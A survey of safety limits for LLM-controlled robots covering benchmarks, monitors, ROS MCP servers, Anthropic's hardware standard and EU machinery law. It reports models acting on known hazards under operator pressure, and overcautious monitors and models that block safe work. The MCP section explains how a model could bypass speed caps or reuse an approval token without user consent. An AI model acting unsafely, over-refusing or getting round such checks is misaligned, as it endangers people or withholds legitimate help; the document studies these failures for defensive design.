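The benchmark also shows why a more capable planner isn't necessarily a safer one. Across the 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was close to

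*S* = *F* × *I*

where *F* is the share of plans that work and *I* the share that avoid danger, whether or not they work. Between Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, *F* rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, but *I* rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. By this formula, safe completions went from about 0.2% to 27% of tasks, and plans that work but cause harm went from about 0.3% to 25%. The small model was mostly harmless because its plans didn't work.

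### Knowing about a hazard and acting anyway

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compares what models say with what they do. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless request with a hazard in the scene. In one, a user asks for a knife to be moved, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. In another, a user asks for a candle to be lit, but it is a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. The only safe response is to decline and tell someone. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times, without mentioning the hazard.

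Alt ran each task in six settings, from chatting about an imaginary robot to controlling a simulated arm. Averaged over six models, the share of episodes with the unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10%.

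The 47% includes episodes in which the model gave in to the operator, so it overstates how often a model does the dangerous thing when first asked. With only eleven tasks, Alt also provides little evidence about which step towards a real robot causes the increase. But the overall increase appeared in all eleven tasks, and some differences were very large. Models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes across the three settings where they answered a single question about it in words and the one where they wrote out a plan. When they issued calls one at a time, they did so in 69 of 120.

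In 55% of the unsafe episodes with step-by-step control, the model pointed out the danger before acting, and in 32% it didn't mention it at all. A good score on a hazard quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to act. The tool schema could make use of these warnings by requiring a `hazard` argument in every call, and the validator could hold any call in which the model fills it in. This check would be simple to add, but it would miss hazards the model doesn't detect, and the model might learn to leave the argument empty.

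### Monitors that stop too early

A second model can watch the robot and stop it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 videos of household robots about to cause an accident. It counted alarms as premature if they came before the robot visibly began to do something dangerous. The best time for an alarm was between that moment and 0.2 seconds before the accident became unavoidable.

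| Monitor | Premature | In the best window | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 9% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.1 missed few accidents, but mostly because it raised the alarm before any hazard was visible. The remaining alarms came late. Every video contained a hazard, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would have missed nothing. Pu and colleagues conclude that the false stops make the top-scoring models impractical.

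HD-Guard uses a small model to screen the video and passes unclear cases to a larger one. It took 3.1 seconds on average. In that time, an arm moves 31 cm at 0.1 m/s and could move more than 4 m at 1.5 m/s, so a monitor with this delay is useful only for a slow arm.

Monitors that check plans can also be overcautious. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 42.8% of safe cases as safe. A much smaller model trained for the job recognised 61.5%, so it would still have blocked more than a third of safe cases. Passing doubtful cases to a person avoids some of these refusals, but Sinha and colleagues warn that too many handovers can overwhelm the people responsible and add delays.

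### What slow motion costs

A low speed limit lengthens every movement. To travel a distance *d* at a top speed *v*, accelerating and braking at a rate *a*, an arm needs

*t* = *d*/*v* + *v*/*a*

provided that the distance is long enough to reach top speed. Suppose the example arm moves boxes between two points 0.6 m apart, with *a* = 5 m/s². Each cycle consists of a move there, a move back, one second to grip and one second to release. If a language model controls the arm, each of these four steps needs one call.

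| Speed limit | One move | Cycle without a model | Cycle with 2-second calls | Cycle with 40-second calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 3.4 s | 11.4 s | 163.4 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.3 s | 4.6 s | 12.6 s | 164.6 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 2.5 s | 6.9 s | 14.9 s | 166.9 s |
| 0.15 m/s | 4.0 s | 10.1 s | 18.1 s | 170.1 s |

When an arm runs without a language model, lowering its speed limit from 1.5 to 0.15 m/s reduces output from about 1,060 to 360 boxes an hour. When a model controls the arm and each call takes 40 seconds, the same change makes the cycle only 4% longer, because the arm spends nearly all its time waiting. Anyone who controls an arm with a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra can therefore set a very low speed limit and lose almost no output. The loss becomes larger as models get faster, or when a single call starts a long sequence of movements.

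Most of the lost time comes from the lowest speed limits. Raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.5 m/s saves 5.5 seconds per cycle, and raising it further to 1.5 m/s saves only another 1.2 seconds.

### Jobs that need force

Some jobs are impossible below a certain force, however long the robot takes. Suppose a jar lid 7 cm across needs a torque of 4 N·m. Two fingers that each press with force *N* can apply a torque of 2*fNr*, where *f* is the coefficient of friction and *r* the lid's radius. With *f* = 0.5, each finger has to press with 114 N. A gripper limited to 50 N, the maximum for a Class I robot, can apply only 1.75 N·m, so it slips.

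Supporting a person takes even more force. If someone who weighs 70 kg puts half their weight on the arm, it has to carry 343 N, more than twice Hyundai's factory force limit of 150 N. An arm that gives way or shuts down at its force limit would do so just as the person starts to rely on it. Cautious prompts can also prevent a model from helping, as when the do-no-harm rule stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from giving any helpful grasps.

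An engineer can write separate tools for jobs that need more force instead of raising the general limit. A tool called `open_jar` could allow a high torque around the lid's axis and keep the force low in every other direction. The model could still call the tool when the gripper is around someone's wrist, so the tool should first check that the gripper is holding a jar.

### When stopping causes harm

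Stopping can also cause harm, sometimes with more energy than the movement it interrupts. If a power cut opens the gripper and a 2 kg pot falls 1 m, the pot hits the floor, or a foot, with about 20 joules, compared with 13.5 joules for the 12 kg arm moving at 1.5 m/s. An arm that locks its brakes while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, and one that freezes while holding a pan over a flame lets the oil overheat.

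A legged robot has to keep moving to stay upright. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot with its centre of mass at height *h*, moving at speed *v*, can come to rest only if it puts a foot ahead of its centre of mass by

*x* = *v* × √(*h*/*g*)

A robot walking at 0.5 m/s with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground has to place its foot about 13 cm ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If a stop command freezes the legs before the foot gets there, the robot tips over. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.6 m releases about 206 joules, or 15 times the energy of the fast arm. To stop safely, such a robot has to finish the step and then stand still or crouch, which requires working motors and a working balance controller.

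The right way to stop therefore depends on what the robot is doing. An arm with an empty gripper can simply brake. An arm holding a full pot should put it down first, and one that has trapped a person's hand should back off.

### Limits that vary with the scene

One fixed set of limits can't suit an empty room, a crowded kitchen and a tight jar, so the obvious reply is to let the limits depend on the situation. Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues (2025), in *SafeHumanoid*, built a system that does this for the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid. It adjusts speed and also stiffness, which determines how hard a joint pushes back when something holds it away from its target. Each joint applies the torque

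*τ* = *K*ₚ(*q*_ref − *q*) + *K*_d(*q̇*_ref − *q̇*) + *τ*_ff

Here *q* is the joint's angle, *q*_ref is its target, *K*ₚ is the stiffness and *K*_d is the damping. A dot over an angle marks its speed, and *τ*_ff is the torque that holds up the arm's weight.

In SafeHumanoid's settings, the stiffness *K*ₚ ranges from 10 to 60. If the unit is N·m per radian, and a person's hand blocks the arm 0.1 radians short of its target, 0.4 m from the joint, the arm pushes with 15 N at *K*ₚ = 60 and 2.5 N at *K*ₚ = 10. But a robot that always used low stiffness would spill drinks, because its arm would sag under any weight the controller didn't know about. A half-kilogram bottle in the robot's hand would make the arm sag by nearly 8 cm at *K*ₚ = 10, compared with 1.3 cm at *K*ₚ = 60.

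SafeHumanoid chooses between such settings in several steps:

1. The robot's head camera sends one or two pictures a second to a separate computer.
2. A vision-language model, Molmo-7B, fills in a fixed form that covers the task, the object, how fragile it is and whether a person is present.
3. Software compares the form with descriptions of 16 scenarios and picks the closest.
4. The robot applies that scenario's stiffness and damping for 14 joints, along with one of three speeds.

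The model never writes a stiffness or a speed. Mahmoud and colleagues had tested all 16 settings on the robot, compared them with ISO guidance, and discarded any that caused oscillation or excessive force. The robot uses a cautious fallback setting if no scenario matches well, two match almost equally, or the connection fails.

In six tabletop tasks, including wiping, handing over a cube and pouring from a bottle, the system became softer and slower when a hand appeared and returned to normal when the hand left. It also chose suitable settings for a pin, which wasn't in the database. However, a test counted as a success if the settings changed in the right direction. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how hard the robot pressed on anyone or how much time the adjustments saved, so their claim that the system is safer than a robot with fixed settings rests on qualitative evidence.

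New settings took up to 1.4 seconds to arrive. At 0.25 m/s the arm moves 35 cm in that time, and many people would reach past a robot that is closer than that.

### Steering to a safe action

A guard can also correct a dangerous action instead of refusing it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that a system can cause a crash by refusing to steer a fast car near an obstacle. Their guard, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns from simulated accidents which situations it can still recover from.

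For each action, ReGuard estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle or the edge of the road if the car took that action and ReGuard then did its best to avoid a crash. Suppose the estimates are 0.4 m for steering left, −0.2 m for going straight and 0.1 m for steering right. The negative estimate means that going straight would make a crash unavoidable. ReGuard lets the driving model steer left or right, but if the model chooses to go straight, ReGuard steers left instead. Unlike a control barrier function, which needs a formula from an engineer, ReGuard learns to make these estimates from experience.

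ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8% when it drove the simulated car itself. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached it safely in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A guard that knew the car's exact position reached it safely in 85.2%, so some of ReGuard's failures were probably hard to avoid.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise other models and compared it with a guard that could only stop. The stop-only guard had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever that guard intervened. It completed no more runs than the unsupervised models, while ReGuard completed the most.

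ReGuard's main weakness is overconfidence. It identified in advance only 56% of the actions that led to a crash despite its attempts to avoid one. It also needs a simulator that shows what goes wrong, and its definition of failure is fixed during training. A simulator can fairly easily show a car hitting an obstacle, but it is much harder to build one that shows every way a household robot could hurt someone with a kettle.

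### If the model misreads the scene

Variable limits create a new way to fail. If a hand is hidden behind a box, SafeHumanoid's model may describe the scene as having no people. The fallback applies only when a description doesn't closely match a known scenario. This one closely matches a scenario without people, so the robot becomes stiffer and faster next to the hand.

Letting a model set the numbers itself would be riskier. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested whether models follow safety limits for a particular robot, such as a maximum force. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

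The usual answer is to let the model choose any value below a fixed cap that it can't change. How much this helps depends on where the engineer sets the cap. If the cap for the 12 kg arm is 0.15 m/s, a misreading can't make the arm too fast for a hand on the table, but productivity doesn't improve because the model can only slow the arm further. If the cap is 0.58 m/s, which is safe for a free chest, and the model overlooks a hand on the table, the peak force is about 550 N, nearly four times the limit.

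An engineer can avoid this choice by having a safety-rated sensor, such as a laser scanner, switch the outer cap. The cap could be 1.5 m/s when nobody is near and 0.15 m/s otherwise. If someone is close during one cycle in ten, the average box-moving cycle without a model takes 4.1 seconds, instead of 10.1 seconds at a permanent 0.15 m/s. The language model can still choose speeds below the cap, for example when the arm is carrying something fragile.

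The evidence for putting an outer cap on a model's choices is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues intend SafeHumanoid to work beneath safeguards that slow the robot as people approach, but they didn't test what happens when the model misreads the scene. In the ROSClaw experiment, models could choose speeds below a fixed cap, but the driving cap was far above the robot's top speed. A useful test would be to hide dummy hands from the camera and measure the contact force with and without the outer cap.

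An outer cap on speed and force also doesn't address the hazards of the tea or the knife. The equivalent safeguard is a fixed list of things the robot may never pick up, regardless of the model's assessment of the scene. The list rules out some useful tasks, and it works only if the software recognises the object, whereas locking knives in a drawer doesn't depend on recognition.

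## What limits do current robot interfaces and laws impose?

Developers have published several MCP servers that connect a language model to a ROS robot, so users no longer have to write the interface themselves. Most let the model move the robot as soon as the server is running. Few of their descriptions mention a speed cap, and none mentions a force cap.

### MCP servers for ROS

The ROS MCP Server needs no changes to the robot's existing code. The user adds rosbridge, a program that passes messages between ROS and other software. According to *ROS MCP Server*, the project's page on the Python package index PyPI, the model can then find the robot's topics, publish messages on them, call services and actions, and set parameters. In one demonstration, Claude tested the gripper of a production industrial robot with only the technicians' manuals as a guide, and found the cause of a fault.

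The page for version 3.1.2 of the ROS MCP server, from September 2026, mentions no speed cap, dry run or human approval. It lists permissions among the features that volunteers could add. An older description, MCP Directory's *ROS MCP Server*, marked permission controls as coming soon.

A model with this much access may be able to get around an existing cap by changing a parameter or publishing on a topic the cap doesn't cover. In recent versions of Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2, speed commands normally pass through a velocity smoother and a collision monitor before they reach `/cmd_vel`, so a model that publishes directly to that topic bypasses both.

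The `move_robot` tool in Playbooks' *ROS 2 MCP Server* takes a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration, and publishes the speeds to `/cmd_vel`. WiseVision's server, described in Glama's *ROS2 MCP Server*, has general tools for publishing messages, calling services and sending action goals.

PolicyLayer's *ROS MCP* covers a server by the developer Yutarop and reports that 12 of its 24 tools can change something, with no built-in limits. PolicyLayer offers a gateway that filters tool calls, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. If one of the tools, `clean_all_ros2_nodes`, shuts down every ROS 2 program, as its name suggests, it would also shut down any speed limiter that runs as one.

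Other projects describe more safeguards. *Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, for example, lists a dry-run mode, velocity clamping and blocked topics, but gives neither the clamp's value nor the default settings, so users should check both.

Glama also lists a server whose developer claims that it simulates the robot's path before the robot moves and corrects excessive speeds "with mathematical proof". The simulation predicts the robot's position and heading, but this alone doesn't show whether a person is in the way.

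The most detailed approval process is in Glama's *rm_mcp*, a server for tuning the motor controllers of RoboMaster competition robots. The model sends test signals to the motors and analyses how they respond. On a real robot, a call that changes something may return `PENDING_CONFIRMATION` and a token. The model is supposed to ask the user for approval and then repeat the call with the token.

If this process works as described, the model receives the token before the user has answered, so it could repeat the call without asking. To enforce approval, the server would need something only the user can supply, such as a button press or a code shown on another screen.

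| Server | How the model can move the robot | Speed cap | Dry run | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROS MCP Server 3.1.2 | Topics, services and actions | – | – | – |
| ROS 2 MCP Server (Playbooks) | Speed and duration, sent to `/cmd_vel` | – | – | – |
| WiseVision | Topics, services and actions | – | – | – |
| Yutarop's ROS MCP | 12 tools that can change something | None, according to PolicyLayer | – | – |
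| Amazing ROS 2 MCP | Topics, services, actions and navigation | Clamp, value not given | Yes | – |
| ros2-mcp-server (Glama) | Not specified | Correction claimed, value not given | Simulation claimed | – |
| rm_mcp | Motor test signals and controller settings | Bounded signals, value not given | Optional for some tools | Token for changes to a real robot |

A dash means that the project's description or tool list mentions no limit. The code may still contain one, and it may lack limits that the description includes.

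Many MCP clients, the programs in which the user talks to the model, ask for approval before each tool call. This helps only if the user understands the numbers in the call. For example, a user who sees a forward speed of 1.5 has to know that the unit is metres per second and that this is too fast.

With the first four servers, the robot's own software and hardware probably set the effective speed limit. An engineer can give rosbridge a list of permitted topics and services, but this doesn't limit the values sent on them. A separate guard can check those values. *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi* presents one for `/cmd_vel`, intended for robots that receive speed commands over unreliable wireless links.

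### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

A more ambitious approach gives every device a standard description that includes its limits. Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). Any language model can use MHS, and its first users are mostly research laboratories and manufacturers.

Each device gets a driver, a program that translates between the device and simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by writing them in plain language or answering an AI agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file. According to Anthropic, the file covers what the device can measure, what can be adjusted and "what safety limits will be enforced". The agent reads the file and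 controls the device through MCP, the command line or a program it writes.

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who uses the reference file to limit a heavy arm's speeds and angles. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which component enforces such a limit. If the driver checks every command, the limit also covers programs that run without the model. If the limit is only text in the file, it works like a prompt, and the model can exceed it.

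A plain-language limit such as "move slowly near people" has to become a number and a condition before code can enforce it. An agent that interviews the user could make a mistake in this conversion, such as recording the wrong unit.

There is little published evidence on safety. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that, in a test at Carnegie Mellon University, MHS blocked all six deliberately induced faults before any hardware moved. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The article doesn't describe the faults or report how often the system blocked valid commands.

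The other results mainly concern speed and reliability. The Carnegie Mellon team connected a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and cameras in eight hours, a job that usually took weeks. At the quantum computing company QuEra, a controller that Claude developed restored a laser's frequency lock in 99.3% of 700 trials.

Anthropic plans to build further safety evaluations with its partners and to publish findings when it makes MHS open source. On 20 November 2026, its announcement still included this plan but no results from those evaluations.

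Anthropic also warns that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated foam in protein samples as a software error and, according to Digital Trends, kept retrying the same command until a person explained that the problem was physical. A limit on the device wouldn't catch this mistake if each retry was within the permitted range. Shivam points out in *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI* that a common driver doesn't improve a model's understanding of friction, weight or unfamiliar objects.

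MHS could still change the defaults that users get, because a manufacturer that supports it could supply every arm with a reference file of cautious settings. Universal Robots plans to support MHS, Doosan Robotics is testing it on its arms, and Hugging Face is adding it to LeRobot, its robotics library.

### Limits on each device or checks on the whole program?

The preview prompted a debate on the ROS developers' forum about whether limits on each device are enough. In *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, the maintainer of URML, a language for robot programs, argues that they aren't, because a device that rejects the fifth action of a bad plan has already carried out the first four. URML's validator checks the whole program before the first action and refuses it if any part breaks a rule.

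URML also keeps a site's limits separate from the manufacturer's, so a factory could limit an arm to 0.15 m/s even if its maker allows 1.5 m/s.

Laboratory equipment is another reason to check the whole program. When an arm puts a plate into a liquid handler, the arm and the handler's moving head may both be allowed in the same space, but not at the same time. They could collide even if each stays within its own limits.

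But a whole-program check needs a complete program, and an MHS agent can change its next steps as results come in. The validator would have to check each new part separately or work out in advance every value the program might produce.

Julio's xZane software, described in *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, compares each action with limits that the installer has declared. A second layer monitors sensor data and can intervene regardless of the model's output, and the robot's own safety function works underneath both. Julio has run xZane on a mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum.

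xZane doesn't read the user's instruction at all. A developer of robot safety tests supported this choice in a reply, reporting that rewording an instruction pushed a robot policy outside its safe range in 44 of 50 matched pairs, although the wording never looked unsafe. A check on the text would therefore have missed the problem.

The same developer asked makers of such guards to publish how often they stop harmless work. The developer's own test raises an alarm in about 4% of harmless episodes, so a robot that does 100 harmless jobs a day would be interrupted about four times. Julio answered that xZane's sensor layer gives a false alarm only when a sensor registers a hazard that isn't there, for example because of dust or glare. That answer doesn't cover the first layer, which can block harmless actions if the installer sets the limits too tightly.

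The participants described their own projects, and none presented a comparison of the designs on the same tasks. The designs are also compatible, so a robot could use both.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and covers software-driven and AI-enabled machines more explicitly (van der Zwaan, 2026). The regulation doesn't set a maximum speed or force for robot arms. Manufacturers must assess the risks and meet general safety requirements, while standards such as ISO 10218 provide the numerical limits.

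The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which explain the purpose of its binding articles, count software as a safety component if it performs a safety function and a company places it on the market independently. According to Mondaq's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023), such software needs an EU declaration of conformity, instructions for use and a CE mark.

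#### Can a software cap be a safety function?

A speed cap in ordinary software can count as a safety function if the protection of people depends on it. Article 3 defines a safety function as one that serves a measure to protect against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

Suppose the 12 kg arm has a safety-rated limit of 0.15 m/s and the tool server has a lower cap of 0.12 m/s. If the server's cap fails, the arm still can't exceed the speed that the risk assessment allows, so the server probably doesn't perform a safety function. But if the safety-rated limit stays at 1.5 m/s and the installer relies on the server's cap to protect a hand on the table, the cap performs a safety function and the server has to meet the legal requirements for one. An ordinary program on a networked computer would be hard to make reliable enough to meet them, given the requirements of ISO 13849.

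Under Annex III of the Regulation, the manufacturer sets safety limits in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could cause danger. This rules out a tool that lets a language model raise a safety limit to a dangerous value. Manufacturers must also store data on each decision made by safety-function software, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers.

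TNW argues that an MHS file that limits an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so the file's author may have written a regulated safety component. This is possible, but the file alone doesn't establish it, because it may only describe a limit that the arm's own safety system enforces. A laboratory that writes a file for its own arm also isn't placing a component on the market.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess six categories of machinery and components. Two of these involve machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A fixed speed cap in ordinary code doesn't fall into either category. A learned system that decides when to slow the robot near people might, although it is less clear whether a model that stops learning before release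 counts as self-evolving. Keeping the language model out of the safety function avoids this question.

#### Who is responsible when someone adds a language model?

In a new installation, the integrator is often legally the manufacturer. Suppliers usually sell an industrial arm as partly completed machinery, because it can't do a specific job until someone adds a gripper, a program and safety equipment. The company that completes the machine has to assess its conformity. The company's risk assessment must cover interactions between components and any software updates the company foresees, so it should also cover a planned change of language model.

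When someone adds a language model to a machine already in use, the outcome depends on whether this is a "substantial modification". The recitals give three conditions for a physical or digital change:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires significant new protective measures.

If all three conditions hold, the person who makes the change has to carry out a new conformity assessment. Article 18 treats that person as the manufacturer of the modified machine, unless they are a non-professional modifying a machine for their own use.

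Suppose an arm packs boxes and always keeps its gripper 40 cm above a table where people work. If a company adds a language model that only chooses the order of the boxes, the change is probably not substantial. If the model can also lower the gripper to the table, the company may need a laser scanner and a lower safety-rated speed, and would then have to reassess the machine. The model's supplier doesn't take on the duty to reassess merely because the company uses its model.

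Manufacturers also have to allow for consumers' lack of knowledge and experience. For a household robot, it would be hard to justify a speed cap that works only if the owner knows to switch it on.

Responsibility for conformity is separate from liability for an injury. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly extends strict liability to software and AI, and that member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective but not that its maker was at fault. A software supplier could therefore have to pay damages even if the integrator was responsible for the machine's conformity.
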